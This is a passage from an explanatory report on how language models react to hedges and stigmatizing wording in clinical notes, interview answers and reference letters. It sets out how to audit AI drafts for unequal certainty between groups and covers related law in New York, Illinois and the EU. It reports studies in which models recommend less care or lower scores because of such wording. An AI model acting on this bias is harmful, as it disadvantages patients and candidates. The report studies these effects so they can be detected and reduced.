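All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatizing language, although some models' choices hardly changed for some conditions. One stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and the shift grew with four sentences and again with seven. With this many notes, even a small shift would be statistically significant, so the result for one sentence doesn't mean that a single "insists" usually changes the treatment.

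Doubt reduced the treatment scores more than blame or maligning did. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because no laboratory test confirms the condition, so a model has little evidence besides the patient's account.

The wording mattered far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. The comparison is a little uneven, since changing a name alters only a word or two, while the most heavily altered notes differ in nearly every sentence. Still, if clinicians write "insists" more often about Black patients, the models could recommend less treatment for them even if race itself did not affect the recommendations. An audit that changed only the patient's race would miss this.

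Huang and colleagues kept vital signs and test results identical, but some of their rewrites changed other facts. The neutral sickle cell note mentions "about 8–10 pain crises per year", while the stigmatizing one calls the man "narcotic dependent" and "in our ED [emergency department] frequently". "Sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". A doctor might reasonably treat those two men differently. The doubt phrases usually change less of the factual content, as when "his symptoms have not improved" became "he claims that his symptoms have not improved", so the finding about doubt is less open to this objection.

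The scoring also assumes that more treatment is better, which isn't always true of scans, surgery or opioids. The experiment shows that wording changes a model's choice, but it doesn't show that every neutral note led to the right choice.

The models also answered a questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes, such as how much they respected the patient. Scores fell in every model and for every condition. Huang and colleagues infer that the language damages a model's underlying representation of the patient, but a questionnaire can't show that. One item asks how likely the patient is to "fail to comply with medical advice", and any competent reader of a note that says "noncompliant" would give a worse answer.

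### Reasoning and rewriting as remedies

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. In one, they raised the model's reasoning from off or minimal, as in the main experiment, to a high or maximum setting, so that it worked through the case before choosing. In the other, they had the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from that version.

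Reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases increased. In the cirrhosis case, it had almost no benefit at the highest numbers of these phrases. Rewriting worked less well than reasoning, and neither improved the attitude scores much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to identify stigmatizing language even while it influences them. Missing information may be another reason. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man had trouble getting to an appointment because he now has to push his wheelchair three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing note mentions the three blocks but doesn't give them as the reason he "no-showed". The rewriting instructions prohibited adding any interpretation, so a careful model could change "no-showed" to "missed" but could not restore the reason.

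### Interview answers that begin "I think"

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested whether models mark down job candidates who hedge about themselves. They wrote a hedged and a confident answer to each of 100 interview questions for software engineers. Seven models, most of them small and all now old, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20 ten-question interviews in each style.

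Hedged answers averaged 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, so hedged answers scored 20% lower. The paper gives the figure as 25.6%, which is roughly the gap divided by the hedged score instead of the confident one. The difference is large enough to matter in practice, because a score of 3 means that an answer meets the requirements. The average hedged answer scored below 3 with every model, while the average confident answer reached 3 with all but one. The models were also more likely to reject candidates who hedged, or to advance them only "with reservations".

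Some of the gap may come from differences in content. In one pair of answers about juggling several projects, the hedged candidate says, "I try to prioritize tasks based on urgency and impact", while the confident one mentions using task management tools. Kharchenko and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and considered them equivalent, but this confident answer is more specific. Among the interviews the researchers read closely, the models' evaluations noted missing detail in 90% of the hedged ones and 80% of the confident ones.

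The benchmark also exaggerates how much real groups differ in hedging. Kharchenko and colleagues cite a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. A model that marks down hedging would therefore disadvantage women on average, but by much less than the score gap between answers written to hedge and answers written to avoid hedging.

The researchers then tried to close the gap in three steps. First, they told the models not to penalize hedging. Next, they added worked examples and asked the models to explain their reasoning. Finally, they trained the models further (fine-tuning) to give both versions of an answer the same score. The table shows how many points lower hedged answers scored at each stage.

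| Model | Original | Instruction | With reasoning and examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | not trained |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | not trained |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
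| Average | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.228 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives Phi-4 an original gap of 1.03, but only 0.53 fits the published averages.)

The instruction alone cut the average gap by about a tenth, and it made two models worse. Adding reasoning and examples brought the total reduction to 23%, again with large differences between models.

Fine-tuning worked best, but the published reduction of 65.8% compares the average for five fine-tuned models with the original average for all seven. The researchers lacked the resources to train the other two, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had by far the largest gap. For the five trained models alone, the average fell from 0.551 to 0.228, a reduction of 59%.

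Even that figure needs a caveat, because the training rewarded a model only for scoring the hedged and confident versions alike, not for telling a good answer from a bad one. A model that gave every candidate a 3 would have no gap and would be useless for hiring.

### AI judges before 2025

An earlier study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tested five models that are now obsolete, so its results are mainly of historical interest. The models used a reference answer to mark answers to factual questions as right or wrong. The researchers added phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty without changing the facts.

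Most of the models penalized answers that expressed doubt. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers in their original form, but only 47.8% after the researchers added expressions of doubt. GPT-4o's acceptance rate on the same answers fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the answers when they expressed doubt. Changing the prompt only partly reduced the penalty.

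Expressed doubt hardly changed the accuracy of human judges, which was 87.3% on the plain answers and 87.0% on the uncertain ones. This need not conflict with the experiments on professors and medical trainees, because these judges had a reference answer to check against. A hiring committee has no reference answer, so it has to rely more on how sure the referee sounds.

### When one model drafts and another screens

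An employer might use one model to screen letters that another model drafted. Suppose that the drafting model hedges in a share $h_A$ of its letters about group A and $h_B$ of those about group B, and that the screening model passes a share $p_0$ of plain letters and $p_1$ of hedged ones. If the letters are otherwise equal, the difference between the groups' pass rates is

$$D = (h_A - h_B)(p_0 - p_1)$$

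If 30% of women's letters and 20% of men's contain hedges, and a screener passes 50% of plain letters but only 20% of hedged ones, then 41% of women and 44% of men pass. The ten-point gap in hedging leads to a three-point gap in passing, so one round of screening doesn't widen the gap in percentage points, but women are 6.8% less likely than men to pass.

That disadvantage grows if the same letter has to get through several rounds. After three independent rounds, 9.0% of women and 10.2% of men remain, and women are 11.5% less likely to get through. In this example the disadvantage cannot exceed 12.5%, because 70% of the women's letters and 80% of the men's contain no hedge.

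The disadvantage could be greater if a screener reacts more strongly to each additional hedge, as the nine medical models did to each additional batch of stigmatizing phrases. In the psychology letters that Madera and colleagues coded, the difference between women and men was mainly in letters that raised doubt more than once, and such a screener would mark those letters down most. The screening model might also add doubt if it summarizes a letter before scoring it.

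A hedge could do more harm if many employers use the same model to read letters, because a candidate whose letter says "might" may get the same reaction from all of them. Among several human readers, some will ignore the word even if it bothers the others.

Researchers have tested complete chains of this kind, but for other features of the writing. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for 500 combinations of candidate and job, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the screening models were given only the letter, the choice of writing model changed a candidate's average score by up to about one point. When they were also given the CV, the advantage of the most favored writing model shrank from 0.45 points to 0.12. In the worst pairing, about two of 25 strong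 candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. The study didn't compare demographic groups, but it suggests that a screening model relies less on a letter's style when it has other evidence.

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) did compare groups. Four older models summarized 1,073 fictional résumés, each under eight names that signaled different combinations of race and gender. In every summary, three sentences stated facts and a fourth assessed how well the candidate fitted the job. The facts hardly changed with the name, but the assessment sometimes did. Llama wrote that one candidate for chief executive had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, but wrote "staff management" under a Black man's name. Neither phrase contains a hedge, but "staff management" implies that the candidate has already used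 the skill. Gemma wrote about women's "ability" in a similar way in the London care summaries.

Two models then scored the candidates' fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often swapping one name for another changed whether a candidate passed, using a pass mark of 6. Gemma wrote the summaries in this test.

| What the screener read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
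| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the screeners read the résumés directly, some racial groups consistently scored higher than others. When the screener saw only the assessment, no group consistently did worse, but results were least stable, so summarizing in this chain replaced a pattern of bias with something closer to chance.

Much of the instability came from variation between runs rather than from the names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the assessment unusually strongly, running the model again with the same name also produced an unusually large change. Nghiem and colleagues measured how agentic and how subjective the assessments were, not how much they hedged. Their results therefore can't show what would happen if a drafting model consistently hedged more about one group. A consistent difference would not average out as random variation does.

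## How to audit drafts for unequal certainty

Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results on the same London care records, so an employer, hospital or lender has to test the model it uses, with its own prompt and records. An auditor could do so in seven steps:

1. Collect real fact sheets, such as managers' notes, visit transcripts or loan files.
2. Make two versions of each sheet that differ only in the person's name and pronouns.
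3. Have the tool draft a document from each version, with the prompt and settings that staff use.
4. Remove names, pronouns and other signs of the group from the drafts.
5. Mark each hedge and its target.
6. Compare the two drafts in each pair, allowing for length, and test whether chance could explain the difference.
7. Repeat the audit whenever the model or prompt changes.

### Building the pairs

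Real fact sheets are better than invented ones, which tend to be tidier than an ordinary manager's notes. A random sample from the past year shows what the tool does in everyday use. The auditor may also want extra borderline cases, where gaps were largest in the lending experiments, but should report them separately so that they don't distort the average.

The London care study shows how to swap gender in a real record and drop the cases where the swap makes no sense. If a model does the swapping, people should check a sample. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* used a model to alter accounts of personal conflicts. Two reviewers read 100 of the altered texts and found that 94% passed every check. A 6% failure rate would be a problem if most of the failures came from swapping in one direction, for example if the swap made women's notes slightly clumsier.

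The auditor should copy the deployed prompt exactly, including where the instructions sit. The same study had four models, all now old, judge 1,200 conflicts under three arrangements of the task: one that asked for the explanation before the verdict, one that put the instructions in a separate system message, and one with no instructions. The structured arrangements agreed on only 67.6% of verdicts, given the same facts. The study measured verdicts, not wording, but an audit run in a plain chat window could easily miss a gap in certainty that the company's template produces.

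Auditors should generate each draft in a fresh session with memory off, unless staff use the tool with memory on. They should also generate the two drafts in a pair close together, because a supplier can update a hosted model without notice.

### Marking hedges without knowing the group

A coder who expects more doubt about women may find more of it. The auditor can replace "Maria" and "she" with "the candidate" before anyone reads the draft, although a mention of maternity leave will still reveal her gender.

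For each hedge, the coder records whether it casts doubt on the person's ability, word or need, or on the writer's own inference. The coder also records whether the hedge weakens a favorable statement or softens a criticism, and marks faint praise separately.

The auditor should choose one main measure before seeing the results. Four targets and five comparisons between groups make 20 tests. Even if the tool treats everyone alike, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tests will look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

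A difference in draft length can also create a gap. Suppose a tool uses 0.6 hedges about ability per 1,000 words for everybody, scattered at random. A 300-word draft then has a 16.5% chance of containing at least one, and a 345-word draft has an 18.7% chance. If women's drafts are 15% longer, as Textio found for ChatGPT's reviews in 2023, the yes-or-no score will show a gap of about two percentage points even though the rate of hedging is equal.

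The simplest way to adjust for draft length is to report hedges per 1,000 words alongside the yes-or-no score. A conditional logistic regression, which compares drafts only within their own pair, can also include length as a variable. But adjusting for length can hide harm. If the women's drafts are longer because the model added a paragraph of remarks expressing doubt, the extra length is part of the unequal treatment, so the auditor should also publish the unadjusted result.

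### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An employer makes 400 pairs of draft performance reviews, each pair from a different set of manager's notes. Coders record whether each draft hedges about the employee's ability.

| | Man's draft hedges | Man's draft doesn't hedge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's draft hedges | 30 | 52 | 82 |
| Woman's draft doesn't hedge | 28 | 290 | 318 |
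| Total | 58 | 342 | 400 |

The tool hedged about ability in 82 of the women's drafts (20.5%) and 58 of the men's (14.5%), a gap of 6 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 80 pairs in which the drafts differ. The other 320 pairs don't favor either side. If gender made no difference, the 80 should split about evenly, 40 each way. With *b* pairs where only the woman's draft hedges and *c* where only the man's does, the statistic is

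$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(52-28)^2}{52+28} = 7.2$$

A value this large gives a *p*-value of about 0.007, so chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided split. An exact version of the test, which is safer when few pairs differ, gives about 0.01. A test that treats the 800 drafts as unrelated would give about 0.026, because it ignores that each pair came from the same notes.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap, with *n* pairs, is

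$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.060 \pm 0.043$$

or about 1.7 to 10.3 points. The employer can be fairly sure that the tool hedges more about women, but not whether the gap is trivial or large.

The *p*-value is a poor measure of how biased a tool is. Gerszberg and colleagues defined bias in their hiring tests as one minus a *p*-value, so that 1 means strong bias. On that scale, the invented audit scores 0.99. An audit a quarter of the size with the same proportions (13 pairs against 7, out of 100), and so the same 6-point gap, has a *p*-value of 0.18 and scores only 0.82.

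### How many pairs to collect

The number of pairs depends on the smallest gap worth finding, *d*, and the share of pairs in which the drafts differ, *q*. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold,

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

If 20% of pairs differ, as in the example, an audit needs about 625 pairs to detect a 5-point gap. With the 400 pairs in the example, it would detect a gap of that size only about 61% of the time.

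| Gap to detect | Pairs needed if 10% differ | Pairs needed if 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 625 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |

Nobody knows *q* before the audit begins, so it makes sense to run about 50 pairs first and estimate it.

Auditors need far more pairs to detect differences in the use of rare words. Lee and colleagues found "claims" in 0.27% of hospital admission notes. An auditor would need about 8,700 pairs to detect that a scribe used "claims" at that rate in notes about one group and at twice that rate in notes about another, if the two drafts in a pair almost never both contained the word. A hospital might do better to test all the words that question a patient's honesty as a single set, provided it fixes the list in advance.

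### When the audit finds no gap

Suppose an employer tests only 100 pairs, and a hedge appears only in the woman's draft in 12 pairs and only in the man's in 8. McNemar's statistic is 0.8 and the *p*-value is 0.37. This result doesn't show that the tool is fair, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 13 points, which includes a gap twice as large as the one in the worked example.

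To support a claim of fairness, the employer has to state in advance the largest gap it would tolerate and then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. If 20% of pairs differ and the true gap is zero, a margin of 3 points either way requires roughly 2,300 pairs for an 80% chance of success. Statisticians often accept a 90% interval here, which reduces the number to about 1,900. Even so, supporting a claim of fairness takes several times more work than finding a moderate bias, which is a reason to distrust quick reassurance from a supplier.

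The margin should be based on how much hedging affects readers' decisions. In the earlier example of automated screening, 50% of the plain letters passed but only 20% of the hedged ones, so each additional percentage point of hedged letters lowered a group's pass rate by 0.3 points. An employer that would accept a 1-point difference between groups' pass rates could then allow a difference of about 3.3 points between their shares of hedged letters. Most employers don't have these figures for their own readers and will have to guess, but it is still better to choose a margin before the audit than afterwards.

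### Word lists, classifiers and AI coders

An audit of 625 pairs produces 1,250 drafts. Coding them at three minutes each would take one person more than 60 hours, so most auditors will want a program to do some of the coding.

A lexicon is the cheapest option, it gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. But it can't identify what a hedge applies to, and Rana and colleagues' list of doubt raisers matched very little in real letters. An audit should also count hedges and boosters separately. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* subtracts the number of hedges, such as "seems", from the number of boosters, such as "clearly", and divides by length to get a net score per 100 words. A draft with three of each therefore scores zero, the same as a draft with neither.

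A trained classifier can use context, as Beach and colleagues' classifier did with "insists". It usually needs hundreds or thousands of hand-labeled sentences, and it may work poorly on documents unlike its training data. A general language model can do the same job from written instructions and a few examples, which makes it easier to set up but harder to predict.

George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* describes a 2026 study in *JAMIA Open* by Teenu Xavier and two colleagues, who tested how well language models of different sizes detect stigmatizing language in clinical notes. The largest model recognized 94% of the stigmatizing language but only 47% of the text that wasn't stigmatizing. The smallest recognized 2% of the stigmatizing language and 99.7% of the other text, so it must have labeled nearly everything harmless.

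These error rates matter for a comparison between groups. If a coder makes the same mistakes on both groups' drafts, the gap it measures is

$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

where sensitivity is the share of hedged drafts that the coder catches and specificity is the share of unhedged drafts that it correctly leaves alone. A coder as accurate as the largest model would turn a true gap of 6 points into about 2.5, since 0.94 + 0.47 − 1 = 0.41. One like the smallest would shrink it to 0.1 points, and the tool under audit would appear fair. Xavier and colleagues tested detection of stigmatizing language, not hedges, so these figures show only how much harm a badly chosen coder can do.

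Examples of stigmatizing language improved accuracy in every model tested. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. Larger models did best at low temperatures, while smaller ones improved at higher ones. The models classified 69% of emergency clinicians' notes correctly but only 56% of plan-of-care notes, and they tended to mistake neutral accounts of complicated illness for judgment. An auditor therefore can't assume that a coder tested on one kind of document will work on another.

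The only safe course is to compare the program with people on the audit's own drafts. Raw agreement can flatter a program when hedges are uncommon. In the worked example, 17.5% of the 800 drafts contain a hedge about ability, and two coders who guessed at random at that rate would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from guessing. An agreement of 85% would give a kappa of only 0.48, which is mediocre.

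*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports such a check, in which two people read 100 samples of models' reasoning and marked whether each contained any checking of its own conclusion. They agreed on 94.9% (kappa 0.90), and an AI coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the human labels on 87% (kappa 0.75). Agreement was lower on whether the checking was genuine or only surface hedging, at 89.5% between the two people (kappa 0.77) and 85% with the AI coder (kappa 0.66). A human check should include drafts in which the program found nothing, because reviewing only flagged drafts would reveal false alarms but not the drafts the program missed.

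A program that codes drafts can also make different mistakes about different groups. If it codes "quietly effective" as faint praise for a woman and as a compliment for a man, it will create a gap that isn't in the drafts. Hiding each person's group from the program reduces this risk, as it does with human coders.

### Names that signal more than race or gender

A name can suggest a person's age, religion and social class as well as gender and race. If an auditor picks Black names most common in poor families and White names most common among graduates, a gap in certainty between the two sets of drafts might reflect class, race or both.

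Some US birth records include the mother's education, so an auditor can choose separate sets of Black and White names common in more educated families and in less educated ones. Comparing Black and White names at the same education level isolates race better, and comparing names of the same race across education levels isolates class. The combined gap is still worth reporting because an applicant with a name from the most penalized set faces all of it.

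Pronouns avoid some of these problems but may introduce others. Gerszberg and colleagues ran their hiring tests once with popular men's and women's names and once with gender-neutral names followed by a label such as "(she/her)". Gender differences in suggested pay were about twice as large with the labels in two of the models, LLaMA 7B and Mistral, which are both now obsolete. Perhaps the labels made gender more obvious, but candidates who put pronouns on a résumé may also seem younger or more politically liberal. In a performance review, the auditor can avoid the label by writing "she" in the notes, as a manager would.

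Whatever the method, one name per group is too few. Comparing Mary with James gave a misleading result in Kaplan's letters. An auditor might use 20 or more names per group, assign them to fact sheets at random, and check that the gap doesn't depend on one or two names.

### Several drafts from one fact sheet

It is tempting to save effort by making ten pairs from each of 40 fact sheets instead of one pair from each of 400. But ten pairs from the same notes are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because something in those notes may prompt the model to hedge about the woman every time. With *m* pairs per sheet, the effective number of pairs is

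$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the differences in pairs from the same sheet. If *ρ* were 0.3, the 400 pairs would be worth only about 108, and the interval in the worked example would widen to about −2 to 14 points. The apparent bias could then be due to chance. The auditor can avoid the mistake by averaging the results for each sheet and analyzing the 40 averages.

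Repeated drafts are still useful for measuring how much a tool's output varies when its input stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged the same text three times. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, so most of those changes were probably noise. Similarly, many of the 80 differing pairs in the worked example would have differed even if both drafts had been about a man. The evidence of bias is that 52 pairs differed in one direction and 28 in the other.

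The same caution applies to repeat audits. Suppose the employer updates its model, tests 400 new pairs and finds a gap of 3 points instead of 6. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the 3-point improvement has a margin of about 6.1 points and could easily be chance. Reusing the old fact sheets usually gives a more precise comparison. But if the employer has been adjusting its prompt until those sheets show no gap, it needs some new ones as well.

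### What swapped names can't reveal

A counterfactual pair can't detect a difference that is already in the notes. If managers write a full page about men and three lines about women, the model has less evidence about the women and may hedge more or invent more.

The auditor can measure the effects of both the name and the notes by sorting the pairs according to whom the notes were really about. Suppose that in the invented audit, 200 sets of notes described women and 200 described men:

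| Notes originally about | Hedges with a woman's name | Hedges with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 24% | 18% |
| Men | 17% | 11% |

The swap makes a difference of 6 points in both rows, the same as before. But real women get drafts from women's notes under women's names, and 24% of those hedge. For real men the figure is 11%. The gap that employees actually experience is therefore 13 points:

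$$24 - 11 = (24 - 18) + (18 - 11) = 6 + 7$$

The name accounts for 6 points of the gap and the notes for the other 7, so an employer that relied on the swap alone would miss more than half of it.

The 7 points aren't necessarily unfair. The women might have been in their jobs for less time, so the managers had less to report. The auditor can compare people with similar jobs and experience, and count the words and concrete achievements in each set of notes. If the women's notes still contain less, the problem comes from the managers or the form they fill in, and a better model won't fix it.

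Other differences need their own tests. For example, testing how accurately a scribe transcribes different speakers requires recordings, not just transcripts with the names changed. A hospital should also keep both the draft and the signed note so it can detect doubt that clinicians add while editing.

### New York City's Local Law 144

The best-known legal requirement to audit employment software is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*. *Null Compliance* describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under the law, an employer can't use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for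 the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a full year could cost as much as $546,500.

The city's rules took effect on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. The rules require the auditor to calculate an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

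The law applies only to tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The rules define this output as a prediction or classification, so the law probably does not cover an ordinary prose review. However, the rules give "assigning a skill or trait to a candidate" as an example of output that can count. An AI-drafted sentence that calls someone a strong leader arguably does that, but the example seems to refer to tags that a program attaches to a résumé.

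For the law to apply, the employer must also use the output to screen people for hiring or promotion and rely on it heavily, meaning that the output is the only factor, counts for more than any other, or overrides other conclusions. As Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out, companies largely decide for themselves whether they meet this test. A manager who reads an AI-drafted review along with sales figures and colleagues' comments could reasonably conclude that the law doesn't apply.

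If an employer uses a model to score reference letters and relies mainly on the score, the law applies, but the audit covers only the scores. The audit could show that women score lower without showing that hedges in their letters are the reason. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure disparate impact only by race and gender, so they leave out age and disability.

The impact ratio can make a wording gap look small. In the worked example, 79.5% of women's drafts and 85.5% of men's contain no hedge about ability, which gives a ratio of 0.93. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so 0.93 would attract little attention, even though women's drafts are 41% more likely than men's to contain a hedge about ability.

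The rules don't require a confidence interval either. In one of the city's examples, three of 12 Asian women scored above the median, which gave them an impact ratio of 0.33. If two more had scored above it, the ratio would have been about 0.56. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these 12 women were 7% of the sample.

A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The consultancy blog *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 problems among 32 companies where the city had found one, and that the city had received only two complaints in two years. The low number of complaints isn't surprising if candidates don't know that a tool has assessed them.

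DCWP has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). By November 2026 the agency had more money and staff, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated employment tools. *Local Law 25 of 2026* (City of New York, 2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but the study adds no duty to examine wording.

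Illinois takes a broader approach. Its law on AI in employment took effect on January 1, 2026, and the notice rules the state proposed in May cover discipline and termination as well as hiring and promotion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* explains that the draft rules apply when an employer uses AI to "influence or facilitate" a decision. An AI-drafted review that a promotion panel reads would fit that description much more easily than New York's. The proposed rules would require employers to notify the employee, but wouldn't require them to count the hedges in a review.

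### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary of the EU's main AI law, lists tools for employment and managing workers as high-risk uses, along with some tools that control access to essential services, such as credit scoring. A tool that drafts performance reviews could well fall into the employment category, and one that helps a lender judge whether someone can repay a loan might fall under credit scoring. An AI scribe that only writes clinical notes doesn't clearly fit either category.

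The Act's 2024 text exempts some tools that do only minor work, such as improving something a person has already finished. A program that corrects the grammar in a manager's review might qualify. But the exemption doesn't cover tools that profile people, and turning an employee's records into a performance assessment probably counts as profiling.

As of December 2026, the duties for these high-risk uses are set to apply from December 2, 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them as part of a package to simplify its digital rules. Parliament approved the change in June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council of the EU gave final approval later that month (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties themselves,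 including risk management, data governance and human oversight, haven't changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the reforms "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

These duties could apply to wording indirectly. A company that has to manage the risk of discrimination in a review-drafting tool would have good reason to check whether the tool expresses more doubt about some employees than others. But the Act doesn't specify how to measure certainty or how large a gap is allowed, so a company might test only ratings and believe it had done enough.

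The employer, as well as the software supplier, may be responsible. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that an organization that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. An employer that writes its own prompt to make a general chatbot assess staff for promotion could be in that position, and would then be responsible for a combination of model and prompt that the chatbot's developer had never tested.

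## Ways to reduce unequal certainty and what they cost

An employer whose audit finds unequal certainty can intervene before the model writes, while it writes, or after it finishes the draft. Researchers have tried most of these fixes on agentic or stigmatizing language, or on decisions about people, but rarely on hedges.

### Hiding gender before drafting

A program can remove the name and pronouns from the notes, have the model write about "the candidate", and then put them back in the draft. If the notes about Maria and Daniel record the same facts, the model receives the same text twice and can't hedge more because of a name. Its drafts will still vary from run to run, but the variation won't favor one group.

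This leaves the rest of the notes unchanged. In the invented audit of performance reviews, it would remove the 6 points of the gap that came from the name but not the 7 that came from what managers wrote.

The remaining text can also reveal the person's gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, from April 2026, measured how often this happens in 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology training program. The researchers replaced names with placeholders and changed male words to female ones, such as "he" to "she" and "father" to "mother". They then trained three older language models to guess each applicant's gender.

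With the pronouns left in, a small model called DistilBERT correctly identified the gender of the person described in 99.9% of letters. Without them, it was right 63.3% of the time. Always guessing "male" would have done better, since 69% of the letters were about men, though the paper calls the model's result well above chance. Averaging the success rates for women and men is fairer, because blind guessing then scores 50%. DistilBERT scored 57% on this measure, so some cues survive, but they are weak.

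The models associated "delightful", "wonderful", "humanitarian" and "children" with women, and "respectful", "humble", "military" and "combat" with men. The paper also treats "leadership" as a male cue, because masking it changed nine guesses from male to female and only three from female to male. But "leadership" appears slightly more often in letters about women, according to the paper's own word scores, so I wouldn't rely on any single word.

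Of the few words that bear on certainty, "believe" and "feel" were each roughly 10% more common in letters about men, and "outstanding" was about 14% more common in letters about women. These differences don't suggest that referees were more doubtful about women, but the paper doesn't test whether they could be due to chance, and "I believe" is often an endorsement.

The researchers next masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives that best predicted gender, up to 60 words per selection method. DistilBERT's average success rate fell by only one percentage point, to 56%. Llama 2's appeared to fall the most, but its scores after masking match those of a model that always answers "male". Masking also leaves gaps in sentences and deletes real experience, such as military service, which is a lot to lose for such a small reduction.

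Gender is harder to hide in a fuller file. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's program, including résumés, essays, transcripts and letters. They neutralized names, pronouns, family terms and gendered organizations. Given one man's application and one woman's, a prediction program could still tell which was which 81.3% of the time, down from 99.6% before the changes.

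Clinicians can use this fix least, because a patient's sex and age are often evidence for a diagnosis.

### Tying each judgment to a fact

A second approach controls what the model may base a judgment on. The instructions could require it to attach a fact from the notes to every judgment, and to choose the certainty of the wording by a rule like this one:

| What the notes record | What the draft may say |
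|---|---|
| The person has done this task, with a good result | "I expect her to do it well" |
| The person has done related work well | "She is likely to do it well", naming the work |
| Nothing relevant | No prediction, and a request to the referee for an example |

Suppose Maria ran a ward for six weeks while its manager was on leave, and filled every shift. An ordinary draft might read, "Maria seems organized and might run a ward well." Under the rule, it would read, "Maria filled every shift in the six weeks she ran the ward, and I expect her to run one well." Daniel's evaluation would use the same wording if his notes showed that he had done the same.

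This is a proposal. No published study seems to have tested whether such a rule narrows a certainty gap.

Isley and colleagues come closest, although they studied selection rather than wording. They treated admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then made biased copies by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting *b* from women's, and trained prediction programs on the copies. For a program that predicts the biased scores perfectly from the information it has,

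$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b\,\Delta$$

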